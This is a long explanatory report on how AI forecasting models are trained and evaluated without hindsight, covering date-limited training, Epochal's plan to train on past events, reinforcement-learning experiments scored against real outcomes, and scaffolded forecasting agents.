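Developers can also train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, did this with two families of small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. They began with 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, then continued training on 65 billion tokens from later years, saving a version each time the training text reached the end of a year, from 1999 to 2024. For a document from 2008, a researcher uses the version trained on text through 2007.

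The cutoffs seem to hold. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested whether instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT could name the winners of US presidential elections. The version whose training data ended in 1999 got none of the five later winners right. A series of versions that each stopped before the election in question also got none right. Llama 3.2, an ordinary model, named all five winners from before its cutoff.

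The wrong answers also show that these models, although they have no hindsight, are too weak to predict much. The series named Bill Clinton for 2000 and George W. Bush for 2008, though both men had served two terms and couldn't run again. For 2020 it produced the string "elect2019:".

Some tasks don't need a strong model. In a study by He and colleagues, language models turned financial headlines into numbers, and a separate statistical method used those numbers to predict the next day's share prices. For the risk taken, trading on these predictions earned about as much with the researchers' small models, which lacked hindsight, as with the much larger Llama 3.1. They conclude that hindsight gave Llama only a modest advantage. Arunkumar and colleagues point to a later family of models, DatedGPT, in which versions trained on text from the period being predicted did have a measurable edge.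 An Epochal agent can't leave the forecasting to a separate statistical method, because it has to plan its own searches and weigh conflicting reports.

Other teams have set much earlier cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on old Polish texts, describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models from a group of economic historians in Zurich. The models were trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the Zurich team says the aims of such work include forecasting elections and reconstructing what people once believed.

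Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from digitised books. They compared it with talkie, the model whose training text ends in 1930, and with two models trained on modern text. Both tests below are multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) |
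|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 at the latest | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 at the latest | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the historical models, because modern tests mention things that didn't exist in 1913. Levine and colleagues measured this effect by training a model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The modern model did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar on basic language and number skills.

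Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scanning explains part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, training a model on ordinary machine transcriptions of old print gave only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions. A simple clean-up raised this to about 70%. A model with a 1996 cutoff would avoid the problem for web pages, which were digital from the start, but not for older books and newspapers.

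Later information also gets into these models through modern library stamps, new introductions and wrongly dated files in collections of old text. For example, talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany despite its 1930 cutoff. Teaching a model to answer questions adds more, because developers normally use conversations written by present-day people or AI systems. Luo and colleagues therefore allowed only answers made up of words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers and acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits. Epochal would face a harder version of this problem, because developers use large amounts of very recent material to teach today's agents to search and reason.

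### Forgetting and disguise

Developers could try to delete what a strong modern model knows about later events, which researchers call *machine unlearning*. Li and colleagues tested only instructions, and they leave open whether changing a model's parameters would work better. Unlearning works best on a narrow subject, but the Lehman bankruptcy affected banking law, unemployment, elections and house prices, and a model could infer the failure from later texts about any of them. To return a model to August 2008, developers would have to remove nearly everything it had learned about the following 18 years, and they would need a different deletion for every starting date.

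Disguising the question is meant to keep a model from using what it remembers, without removing the memory itself. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique called entity neutering, in which a language model repeatedly removes identifying details from a text so that a model reading it can't connect it to what it learned in training. "Lehman Brothers" might become "a large investment bank". Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study in which removing company names from headlines improved a model's trading results even on events from its training period, apparently because what it knew about the companies had distracted it from the news.

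In forecasting, though, the details that identify an event are often the evidence needed to predict it. If the text still mentions a 158-year-old New York bank with heavy mortgage losses, whose smaller rival needed a rescue in March, most models will recognise Lehman. Without those facts, even an expert couldn't make a good forecast. Disguise also works better for a single article than for Time Portal, where the agent searches for names itself. Epochal would have to replace names consistently across a trillion pages, either in advance or as the agent reads.

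### Eleven thousand days

The archive covers about 11,000 days, and a model's cutoff determines how many of them it can use without remembered outcomes. Counting from the start of 1996 to Epochal's launch on 24 November 2026:

| Training text ends | Days after the cutoff | Share of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 147 | 1.3% |
| 31 December 2023 | 1,059 | 9% |
| 31 December 1999 | 9,825 | 87% |
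| 31 December 1996 | 10,920 | 97% |

A model in the first row could be among the best in the world, but it would have less than five months of history to predict. A model in the last row would have almost the whole archive to predict but very little earlier text to learn from. The 7 billion tokens that He and colleagues collected from before 2000 are less than a two-thousandth of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

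That comparison overstates the problem, because He and colleagues kept only carefully filtered text that anyone may use. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1996 cutoff would add decades of books and newspapers, most of them under copyright. The choice is therefore between a 2026 model with months of unseen history to predict and, at best, something like a 2022 model with decades of it.

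A compromise would be to keep the modern model and discard the questions whose answers it remembers. Epochal could ask each question with all tools switched off and drop those the model answers with suspicious confidence. By Zhang and Stadie's formula, memory adds little on obscure events, so thousands of questions about council elections and small-company results from 2008 might remain. But the filter would remove the Lehman question and most of the great surprises from which a forecaster has most to learn. It would also miss vague memories, which by the same formula could still improve scores a lot.

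Epochal could also take its slogan about living through history literally. A model with a 1996 cutoff would forecast the next day, then train on that day's text, and continue to the present, much as ChronoGPT did in yearly steps. The model would never know an outcome in advance. But by 2008 it would have read only what existed by then, and after training on a day's text, it could no longer forecast that day without having seen the outcome. If the engineers found a mistake in their method when the model reached 2015, they would have to go back to 1996, or at least to a version saved before the mistake mattered.

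According to 量子位, the founders want AI to relive tens of millions of yesterdays. With only 11,000 days available, the AI would revisit each one about a thousand times or more. Training on outcomes would then teach the model the history that an early cutoff was meant to keep from it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on who won an election and then asked who will win the primaries that preceded it. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but they argue that it teaches a model to forecast only a short way ahead, because the model has always just learned what happened up to the day before. They would like a training method that penalises memorising particular events, but do not offer one.

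Le Monde Informatique writes that Time Portal lets agents practise forecasting without knowing the outcome in advance, but this is true only if the agent's model did not learn the outcome in training. 雷峰网 is more careful, and reports that Epochal could not erase a model's memory, so it began by isolating the model's environment. By early December 2026 Epochal had not disclosed which model it would train, what its training cutoff would be or how it would deal with remembered outcomes. Epochal could measure the problem without solving it, by asking its model questions from 2008 without web access and comparing the scores with those of a model trained only on text through 2007.

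## Training a model on forecasts whose outcomes are known

Even if Epochal solves the problem of remembered outcomes, it would still have to show that practice on past events makes a model better at forecasting new ones. Since early 2025, several research teams have tried this without Time Portal, using fairly small models and much shorter stretches of history. Their models improved, but part of the improvement probably wouldn't grow with a longer history.

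### Time as a verifier

Epochal's slogan, "time as the universal verifier", borrows from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a method that has greatly improved models in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check called a verifier tests each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. According to 量子位, Epochal aims to turn past events into a bank of such exercises.

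Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *Future-as-Label* ten months before Epochal launched. They described time as a source of free supervision, because the outcome of an event labels every earlier forecast of it as good or bad. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which generates forecasting questions for training.

The labels still take some work, because someone has to decide from later reports whether each event happened. When there are thousands of questions, another language model usually does this. Turtel and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could read news from after the forecast date, and discarded the questions it couldn't settle with high confidence.

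Mistakes by this checker limit what a model can learn. If the checker gets 5% of outcomes wrong at random, it will record events with a true chance of 99% as happening only 94% of the time (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05). A model trained on those records will learn to predict 94% when it should predict 99%.

### The training loop

Reports about Epochal give the outline of a training loop, and the published experiments suggest how to fill in the rest:

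1. The engineers choose a past date. According to 雷峰网, Epochal wants to put AI back on particular days in history.
2. They give the model a question about what happened next. Epochal hasn't explained where its questions will come from.
3. The agent researches the question using only what existed on that date. Epochal built Time Portal for this step.
4. The agent states a probability. 雷峰网 mentions only a judgement on limited information, so the form of the forecast is an inference from other teams' work.
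5. The system compares the forecast with the real outcome, as Epochal says it will.
6. A program turns the comparison into a reward. Epochal hasn't named a scoring rule. Other teams have used the Brier score or the logarithmic score, with the sign set so that higher is better.
7. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the better-rewarded answers more likely. Epochal hasn't disclosed which algorithm it will use.

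The loop can take minutes, even if a question's deadline is a year after the chosen date. 雷峰网 writes that slow training has held back the companies that already build forecasting agents.

### One update, worked through

Most of the published experiments use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

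Suppose a model forecasts the same event four times, giving it chances of 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of about −0.25. The 90% attempt is furthest above the average, so training reinforces it the most, even if 70% was the right forecast. Training reinforces all the text that led to 90%, including any bad arguments.

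Only other questions can correct this. Among 100 similar events that each have a 70% chance, about 30 won't happen, and the 90% forecast does worst on those. The table shows how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.36 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
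| 70% | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| 90% | +0.24 | −0.41 | +0.04 |

Over many questions, the 70% forecast is therefore reinforced most, while 50% and 90%, which are equally wrong, are reinforced equally. On a single question, however, the 90% forecast scores better than the 70% forecast seven times out of ten. It takes about 80 independent questions for the 70% forecast's expected advantage over the 90% forecast to reach 1.96 standard errors.

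The original version of GRPO includes another step that upsets this balance. It divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and r̄ and σᵣ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by σᵣ shrinks the penalties that should discourage overconfidence. The average push becomes 0.25 for the 90% forecast and 0.15 for the 50% forecast, although both are still off by 20 points.

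With only two attempts per question, the effect is worse because the division turns every pair of results into +1 and −1. The higher forecast then gets +1 seven times out of ten and −1 the other three, so the model's forecasts drift towards 100%.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues observed this overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). When they trained a model with the original algorithm, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. With the original algorithm, many forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and in one case the model described a probability as almost zero and then answered 0.000. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) also showed that the division can cause overconfidence on yes-or-no events, a result cited in *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents.

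Removing the division caused the model to mix Chinese into its English and write fragments of nonsense. Turtel and colleagues reduced this by penalizing gibberish and answers without an explanation. Epochal will probably need similar safeguards, because a reward based only on the final number doesn't penalize unreadable reasoning.

### Small models, later events

The first of these experiments used a simpler method. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) collected 12,100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and trained two models with 14 billion parameters each. Each model read news summaries and forecast every question twice. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. The training questions came from July to mid-December 2024, and the test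 questions were decided between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025.

To check whether any gain came from the outcomes, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on the same answers with the rankings shuffled at random. Microsoft's Phi-4 improved from a Brier score of 0.221 to 0.200, but its shuffled copy also improved, to 0.214, so about a third of the gain didn't come from the outcomes. The researchers suspect that Phi-4, which has an early knowledge cutoff, learned some recent news from the training text. The other model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 0.212 to 0.197, and its shuffled copy didn't improve.

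This ranking has the same flaw as a group of two attempts, because it records which forecast was closer but not by how much. The results fit that explanation. The trained DeepSeek model made more nearly perfect forecasts (a Brier score below 0.05 on 33% of questions, up from 23%), but also slightly more that were badly wrong. Bolder forecasts helped on balance in this test. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping such training early, because if it goes on long enough, forecasts can approach 0% or 100%, which probably means the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly.

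Turtel and colleagues tested GRPO and related algorithms on the same small DeepSeek model, training it on 10,000 Polymarket questions and then on a larger set that added about 100,000 questions written by a program. The best result came from an algorithm called ReMax, which also compares rewards with a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

*Future-as-Label* used a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with only 5,120 training questions and the logarithmic score as the reward. These are the Brier scores from the three studies:

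| Model trained | Test questions | Before | After | Others on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 2,300 from Polymarket | 0.221 | 0.200 | GPT-4o: 0.196 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) | the same 2,300 | 0.212 | 0.197 | GPT-4o: 0.196 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion), with ReMax | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3 (235 billion): 0.211 |
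| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 500 written by a program | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3 (235 billion): 0.226 |

In every row, the researchers tested the model on events later than those it trained on, so the gains carried over to new questions. A small trained model could match or beat a much larger one without this training. These results support the central part of Epochal's plan, that a model can learn to forecast better from outcomes alone.

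But the table somewhat overstates ReMax's effectiveness. The score of 0.190 comes from the model trained on the larger set, with seven of its forecasts combined for each question. A model trained with ReMax on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The extra questions and the combining together account for the difference, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

The market price was far more accurate than any of the models. Even so, in a simulation where the ReMax model bet on all 1,265 questions, it made a profit of $52 on $433. Almost all the profit came from questions where the market put the chance between 40% and 60%, which suggests the model sometimes used information the traders had missed.

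Qwen3 improved the most, but it started from a low level. Its Brier score of 0.247 on the Metaculus questions was hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. Much of the problem was poor calibration, and training cut the average calibration error from 22 percentage points to 10. If the errors were about the same size at every level of confidence, the part of the Brier score due to poor calibration fell from 0.22² to 0.10², or by about 0.04, which is more than half of the total gain of 0.068.

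A simple formula that pulled the original model's probabilities towards 50% might have achieved much of that gain. Turtel and colleagues compared their trained model with the original, with the median of seven of its forecasts and with the larger Qwen3, but not with a recalibrated version of the original. The rest of the gain is more interesting, because it would have to come from getting better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

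Some of the test events may also not have been new to Qwen3, because Alibaba hasn't published the model's knowledge cutoff. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3 models for their cutoff and got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. They therefore tested only on events after April 2025, when Alibaba released the models. The test questions in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025. The original model's poor score suggests that it had little knowledge of these events, although training can also teach a model to make better use of the knowledge it has.

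Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions that ask for a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. On events from May to August 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. It also gave more consistent answers to related long-term questions.

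The model's calibration also improved on several benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This is the best published evidence that forecasting practice helps with other tasks, so it matters for Epochal's claim about intelligence. But calibration is only one skill, and a model that better judges how likely its exam answers are to be right hasn't necessarily become better at answering the questions.

In all of these experiments, the models learned to weigh articles or headlines that the researchers supplied, whereas an Epochal agent would have to decide what to search for and when to stop. Two projects from 2026 train agents to do this. *AlphaBet* builds on Forecast-Dojo, a set of date-limited research tools, and rewards an agent according to how each event turned out. *FutureWorld* does the same with events that haven't happened yet, and three open models trained in it improved over successive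 days.

### Writing the questions

Prediction markets don't have enough questions for training at the scale Epochal has in mind. Most of their questions also have only two possible answers, so a model that reasons badly still has a good chance of answering correctly. Chandak and colleagues see this as a source of noise, because training then strengthens the bad reasoning. Lucky guesses are much rarer when a question asks for a name.

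They generated their questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, with the answer taken word for word from the text. Another then checked whether the article really settled each question, chose the best one and removed hints. Here is how many questions remained after each step:

| Step | Questions left |
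|---|---|
| Writing questions | 744,963 |
| Checking that the article settles the question | 295,274 |
| Keeping the best question per article | 157,260 |
| Removing hints about the answer | 150,500 |
| Removing unsuitable types of answer, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Dropping events from before 2024 | 52,183 |

Only 7% of the questions survived, but that is still about one for every five articles. Even at one question per 10,000 pages, Epochal's archive of a trillion pages would yield 100 million, so Epochal is unlikely to run short of questions.

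The quality of the data could limit this kind of training. When the researchers skipped the step that removes hints, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the hints. When they removed hints but left out the other filters, the model needed three times as much data and computation to reach the same level. The supply of good articles is also less certain than the size of the web suggests, since Reuters, the Associated Press and others no longer let even the non-profit archive Common Crawl copy their sites.

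Questions with free answers also need a different reward. In this study, the model gives one answer and the probability *q* that it is right, and scores

$$S=\begin{cases}1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is *c*, stating *q* = *c* gives the highest average score, *c*². This rewards honest probabilities, but on hard questions it gives almost no reason to look for a better answer. Improving a guess from a 5% chance to a 10% chance raises the expected score by only 0.0075. Adding a full point for a right answer increases that gain to 0.0575 without changing the best *q*. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding only right answers damaged calibration and that using only the formula above discouraged exploration, so they combined the two.

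They wrote each question from an article that already contained the answer, which is efficient but favours events that made the news. In *Future-as-Label*, a program instead wrote each question using only articles from before the forecast date, and the checker looked for the answer in later ones. This is less efficient, because some questions turn out to have no clear answer, but it is closer to what a real forecaster faces.

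Time Portal seems well suited to this approach. Epochal could place one agent in March 2003 to write questions and another in June 2003 to look up the answers, although the question writer would still have hindsight from its training data.

### Exercises or a life

Epochal's descriptions could mean either of two training methods. A question bank, as 量子位 calls it, suggests separate exercises. A model might forecast an election in 2011 and then a merger in 1999, starting afresh each time and keeping only a small change to its weights. But the founders' talk of reliving the past suggests an agent that goes through history in order and remembers what happened to it.

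Remembering past mistakes could improve an agent's forecasts. In July 1998 an agent might have expected a loan from the International Monetary Fund to save Russia from default, but Russia defaulted a month later. If the agent kept a note of this mistake, it could consult the note in August 2001, when the fund agreed to lend more to Argentina, which defaulted that December. An agent that made each forecast as a separate exercise could still look up the Russian crisis, but it would find no record of its own mistake.

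Separate exercises are much easier to run than a whole life, because thousands of computers can work on different dates at the same time. The days of a life have to run in order, since each one depends on the agent's memories of the day before. If an agent spends ten minutes on each of the archive's 11,000 days, one life takes 76 days, and extra computers can't shorten it. The engineers would also find it hard to tell which of the agent's many notes had helped it earn a reward.

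None of the teams above has trained a model in this fuller sense. Turtel and colleagues came closest. They showed their model every question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass led to severe overfitting, in which the model in effect learned the outcomes. But the model kept no notes, so its weights were its only memory. FutureSim, a 2026 project by Goel and colleagues, replays the news in order and measures how well models adapt, but it tests models rather than training them.

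*AlphaBet* offers a compromise in which an agent makes decisions about the same event at several dates, as more information comes out, and the final outcome determines the reward for all of them. This could teach the agent when to revise a forecast. Among volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the habit of revising forecasts was correlated with accuracy.

Epochal's language resembles that of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that AI can't go far beyond people by learning from human writing, and that agents will have to learn mostly from their own experience. These agents would act on their surroundings over long periods instead of in short conversations, and their rewards would come from the results of their actions instead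 of from people's opinions of those actions.

Epochal's plan meets the requirement about rewards, since an election result doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the forecast. It would provide a long stream only if Epochal gives agents continuous lives instead of separate exercises. It doesn't let an agent act on the world, because nothing the agent does changes the archive. AlphaStar, which Kroiss worked on, could try an attack in *StarCraft II* and see how its opponent reacted. An agent in Time Portal decides only which pages to read and what programs to run. It can't commission a poll or phone a witness, and if it predicts a bank run, it can't find out whether publishing the prediction would have caused one.

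A model trained on forecasts whose outcomes are known is like a medical student who studies thousands of old case files. The student can become very good at predicting how an illness will develop, but won't learn from the files alone how a patient would have done on a treatment that nobody tried.

### Thirty years of one history

AlphaStar could also play the same opening thousands of times and see many different endings. Each historical event has only one outcome, which makes the probability of rare disasters especially hard to learn. No nuclear war took place between 1996 and 2026. Even if the chance had been 1% a year, the probability of thirty years without one would have been 0.99³⁰, or 74%. But a model trained on the question once for each year gets its best reward every time by answering 0%.

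Correlated outcomes limit training just as they limit testing. If the luck in any two questions has a correlation of ρ, then for learning something general, such as whether a model is too confident, *n* questions are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 questions from one half-year are worth 99 independent ones, and a million would be worth no more than 100.

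This is the best argument for Epochal's long archive. Thirty years contain sixty half-years, which could be equivalent to up to 6,000 independent questions if the periods were unrelated. The real number would be lower, because a recession or a war can last for years, but still far more than any team can get from a few months of Polymarket.

The short experiments have a related weakness. In the study that used direct preference optimisation, the test began ten days after the last training question was decided, so learning anything peculiar to that winter's questions, such as how often the answer was no, would also have helped on the test. The shuffled copies don't rule this out, because shuffling the rankings also removes information about how often the answer was no.

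Training on a longer history risks teaching a model lessons that are out of date. The response rate to Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, so a model that learned from 1990s data how far to trust a telephone poll would need to relearn it. Other patterns, such as how often governments miss their own deadlines, may change much less. None of the experiments with known results trained on events from decades ago, so it is unknown how much training on events from 1998 would help a model predict events in 2027. Epochal could measure this by training one copy of a model on old questions and another on the same number of recent ones, then testing both on new events.

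*FutureWorld* avoids outdated lessons by training only on questions about current events. Its program writes about 2,050 questions a day, removes the poor ones and balances the subjects. But if the answers take a week to arrive, more than 14,000 forecasts have no result yet at any time, and the model may change several times between making a forecast and getting the reward for it. Questions about events a year away would delay the reward by a year, and Epochal wants to avoid that delay by training on past events.

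## How other AI forecasting systems are built

The main alternative to Epochal's plan is to build a *scaffold* around a general model such as Claude or Gemini, without changing the model's weights. A scaffold is a program that leads the model through the research, gives it tools and combines its answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus has estimated that scaffolds improve forecasting about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

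A scaffold also gets better whenever a lab releases a better model. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same research and instructions on 1,417 questions. The newer model had a Brier score of 0.129 and the older one 0.138 (lower is better). The researchers' company, FutureSearch, got that improvement without training anything.

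### A strike in Nigeria

Liptay and colleagues published the full record of an agent forecasting whether ASUU, the union of Nigerian university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and searched a stored copy of the web with reports up to 21 October.

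After its first searches, the agent concluded that the answer was already yes because the current strike had lasted seven days. It then found that the rules excluded strikes that began before 15 October, so it searched for the union's next steps. It found a warning from the union's president that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back", but also a statement that the union would meet again before deciding. Negotiators had reported progress on five of the union's seven demands. The agent's final forecast was 72%.

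The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December. The answer was no, so the agent's Brier score was 0.52. FutureSearch's best forecaster had given a probability of 30% and scored 0.09.

### Splitting and searching

Some scaffolds begin by splitting the question into smaller ones. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, also at FutureSearch, tried this on 500 questions (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). An agent wrote three to five smaller questions for each. For the strike, one of these might have been whether the talks would produce a deal by the end of October. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before making the final forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

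This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gain appeared in 94.4% of random resamplings of the questions, just short of the usual 95%, and the extra research was done two days after the original research. The gain also came entirely from better calibration. The part of the score due to poor calibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones, so a formula that adjusted the original probabilities might have done as well for much less money.

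The evidence for search is stronger. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecasting system of the hedge fund Bridgewater. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.123 without search. With the better of two search services, it scored 0.117 using three queries written in advance, and 0.114 when the agent could choose each query based on earlier results. With the other service, the scores were 0.122 and 0.118, so the choice of service mattered about as much as letting the agent direct the search.

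The much larger gain from search mentioned earlier was measured on only 64 prediction markets. All of them closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, when recent news matters most.

Some models are also much better at research than others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 when it did its own research and a worse 0.153 when Liptay and colleagues gave it summaries of earlier research. For the other three models they tested, the difference was 0.005 or less. But even Opus can search for the wrong things. Asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling bill, it ran 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure. None mentioned COP30, the climate summit Brazil was about to host, even though the summit gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. Opus estimated a 30% chance, and the bill passed two weeks later.

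### Base rates and instructions

In the strike forecast, the agent used a base rate, arguing that the union's warning strikes had usually led to longer ones, although the only example it named was from 2022. The better forecaster instead noted that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. Both are reasonable uses of history, and it is hard to choose between them.

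Agents can miss even the simplest base rate, the share of events that happen. In Bosse and colleagues' full set of 1,499 questions, 29% of the events happened, but the models they tested gave average forecasts of 37% to 42%. If every forecast is 10 points too high, correcting that lowers the Brier score by 0.01, about as much as splitting the questions did. To make the correction, the developer would need to know in advance roughly what share of answers will be yes, which depends on who writes the questions.

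Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether better instructions help. They put 100 questions to four models, using a plain request for a probability and 37 variations on it. These are some of the results:

| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often such events happen | −0.014 |
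| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Answer as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. Bayesian reasoning means starting with a probability and revising it according to the strength of each piece of evidence. With the instruction, the models' forecasts were an average of 20 points from 50% instead of 13, even though it gave them no new information.

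Instructions may still help, because the study could have missed a useful gain. With 100 questions and 37 comparisons, an improvement had to reach roughly 0.016 to count as significant, and in forecasting even 0.01 is large. The models also had no research to work from. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro research summaries, adding detailed forecasting advice significantly improved its score, from 0.141 to 0.129. The same advice made no difference to the Opus agent that did its own research.

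### Averaging and adjusting

Two runs of the same agent rarely give the same probability, because they search for different things and weigh the evidence differently. Averaging them helps by an exact amount. For *m* forecasts *p*ᵢ of an event with outcome *o*, and their average p̄,

$$\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-o)^2}_{\text{average score of the forecasts}}=\underbrace{(\bar p-o)^2}_{\text{score of the average}}+\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{spread of the forecasts}}$$

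Averaging several forecasts gives a Brier score that is lower, and so better, than the single forecasts' average score by exactly the variance of the forecasts. Alur and colleagues scored 0.118 with one run and 0.114 with the average of ten, which implies that the runs typically differed from their average by 6 or 7 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the runs share. Two runs on the strike question gave 72% and 75%, and the average of those forecasts scores only 0.0002 better than the mean of their separate scores.

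Different models disagree more than repeated runs of the same model, so combining them helps more. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* reports an average of two Opus runs, which each scored 0.130 (lower is better), a Gemini run that scored 0.141, and a GPT-5.4 run that scored 0.152. The average scored 0.125, better than any single run, despite including two clearly weaker models.

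It is hard for a language model to do better than plain averaging. In tests by Alur and colleagues, the plain average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, where lower is better. A model scored 0.119 when it picked the best of the ten and 0.117 when it read all ten and wrote its own forecast. It tended to give outliers too much weight. A supervisor agent did slightly better than the average, scoring 0.1125. It looked for factual disagreements among the ten forecasts, ran new searches to settle them, and changed the average only when it was highly confident.

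The last stage adjusts the probability. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving 60% when the evidence supports 85%. They corrected this with a form of Platt scaling, which stretches every forecast away from 50%:

$$p'=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}},\qquad a=\sqrt3\approx1.73$$

This turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%. It brought their system's score down to 0.1076, and only search produced a larger gain. But the formula also makes wrong forecasts more extreme. It would have raised the average strike forecast from 73.5% to 85%, worsening its Brier score from 0.54 to 0.73. Newer models may also have less to gain from the formula. In FutureSearch's tests, poor calibration accounted for only 0.005 of the Opus agent's score, so no adjustment of this kind could have improved it by more than that.

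### FutureSearch's frozen web

FutureSearch is the closest comparison to Epochal because it also develops its forecaster on past events, a method it calls *pastcasting*. For example, Bosse and colleagues produced 1,499 questions that became the second edition of its benchmark, Bench to the Future. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, agents wrote 14,073 draft questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents rejected those that were vague, trivial or hard to settle. FutureSearch then stored about 10,000 web pages for each remaining question and waited for the answers.

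People and programs wrote FutureSearch's questions and saved the pages in its collection before anyone knew what would happen. This avoids two of the problems with Time Portal's early years: questions written with hindsight and pages whose dates nobody can verify. But FutureSearch can't go back further than its own collection. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that an agent searching a stored collection can't find evidence that nobody thought to save.

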